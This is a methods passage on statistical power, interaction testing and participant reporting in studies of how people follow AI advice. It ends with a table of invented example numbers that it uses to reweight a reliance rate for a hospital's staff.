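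Small studies can miss real differences and exaggerate the ones they find. If a study has an 80% chance of detecting an average effect, it has only about a 10% chance of detecting a difference half that size. According to the blog post, the differences that reach significance in such a study will appear, on average, more than three times their true size. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 psychology studies and found a median power of .18 to detect interactions of a typical size, so the typical study would miss them about four times in five.

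Some researchers test each group separately instead of comparing the effects directly. If they find a significant effect in only one group, they conclude that the effects differ. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this as one reason underpowered studies seem to succeed. If the estimated effects are 9 and 6 points, each with a standard error of 4 points, only the 9-point effect is significant. But the 3-point difference between them has a standard error of 5.7 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

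Giving every participant both versions of a treatment can increase statistical power without adding participants. In simulations for *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, designs in which each person experienced both conditions but belonged to only one group increased power by 75%. In a reliance experiment, each person could judge some cases with explanations and others without. However, what people learn in one condition may affect their decisions in the other.

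### What to report about participants

Half of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis acknowledge the limitations of recruiting lay people and using tasks unrelated to their expertise. That warns readers but doesn't help them estimate what another population would do. For that, researchers need to report:

- the target population, and where and when they recruited participants
- the study's title and description on the platform, any quotas, and the language of the task
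- how many people started, finished and entered each analysis, with reasons for exclusions
- participants' AI use, with the same question wording as a national survey from the same year
- AI literacy, with tested and self-rated scores kept separate
- expectations of the AI before the task, and accuracy without its advice
- for each group, the number of people, how much right and wrong advice they saw, and how much of each they followed

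Sample sizes need care because a reported total can exceed the number of observations analysed. Coppock and colleagues reported 101,745 survey responses in 2018. The later *Errata on Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018)* explains that this total counts everyone in each survey wave, and counts some waves several times because they included several experiments. The analyses used 69,599 observations. For one original experiment, the paper listed 1,206 people, but the analysis included only 396. None of the corrections changes an estimate or a conclusion, but someone planning a similar study from the main table would have overestimated how much data supported each result.

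Counts for each group would let readers calculate an estimate for their own population. The following numbers are invented:

| AI use | People | Wrong advice seen | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 180 | 900 | 270 (30%) |
| Less often | 90 | 450 | 180 (40%) |
| Never | 30 | 150 | 90 (60%) |
| All | 300 | 1,500 | 540 (36%) |

A hospital where 20% of staff use AI daily, 40% use it less often and 40% never use it could estimate its rate as 0.2 × 30% + 0.4 × 40% + 0.4 × 60% = 46%, provided that its staff behave like panel members with the same AI use. The weakest part of this estimate is the rate for people who never use AI, which comes from 30 participants. With a standard deviation of 24 points between people, that rate has a margin of error of about 9 points, and it accounts for more than half of the hospital's estimate.
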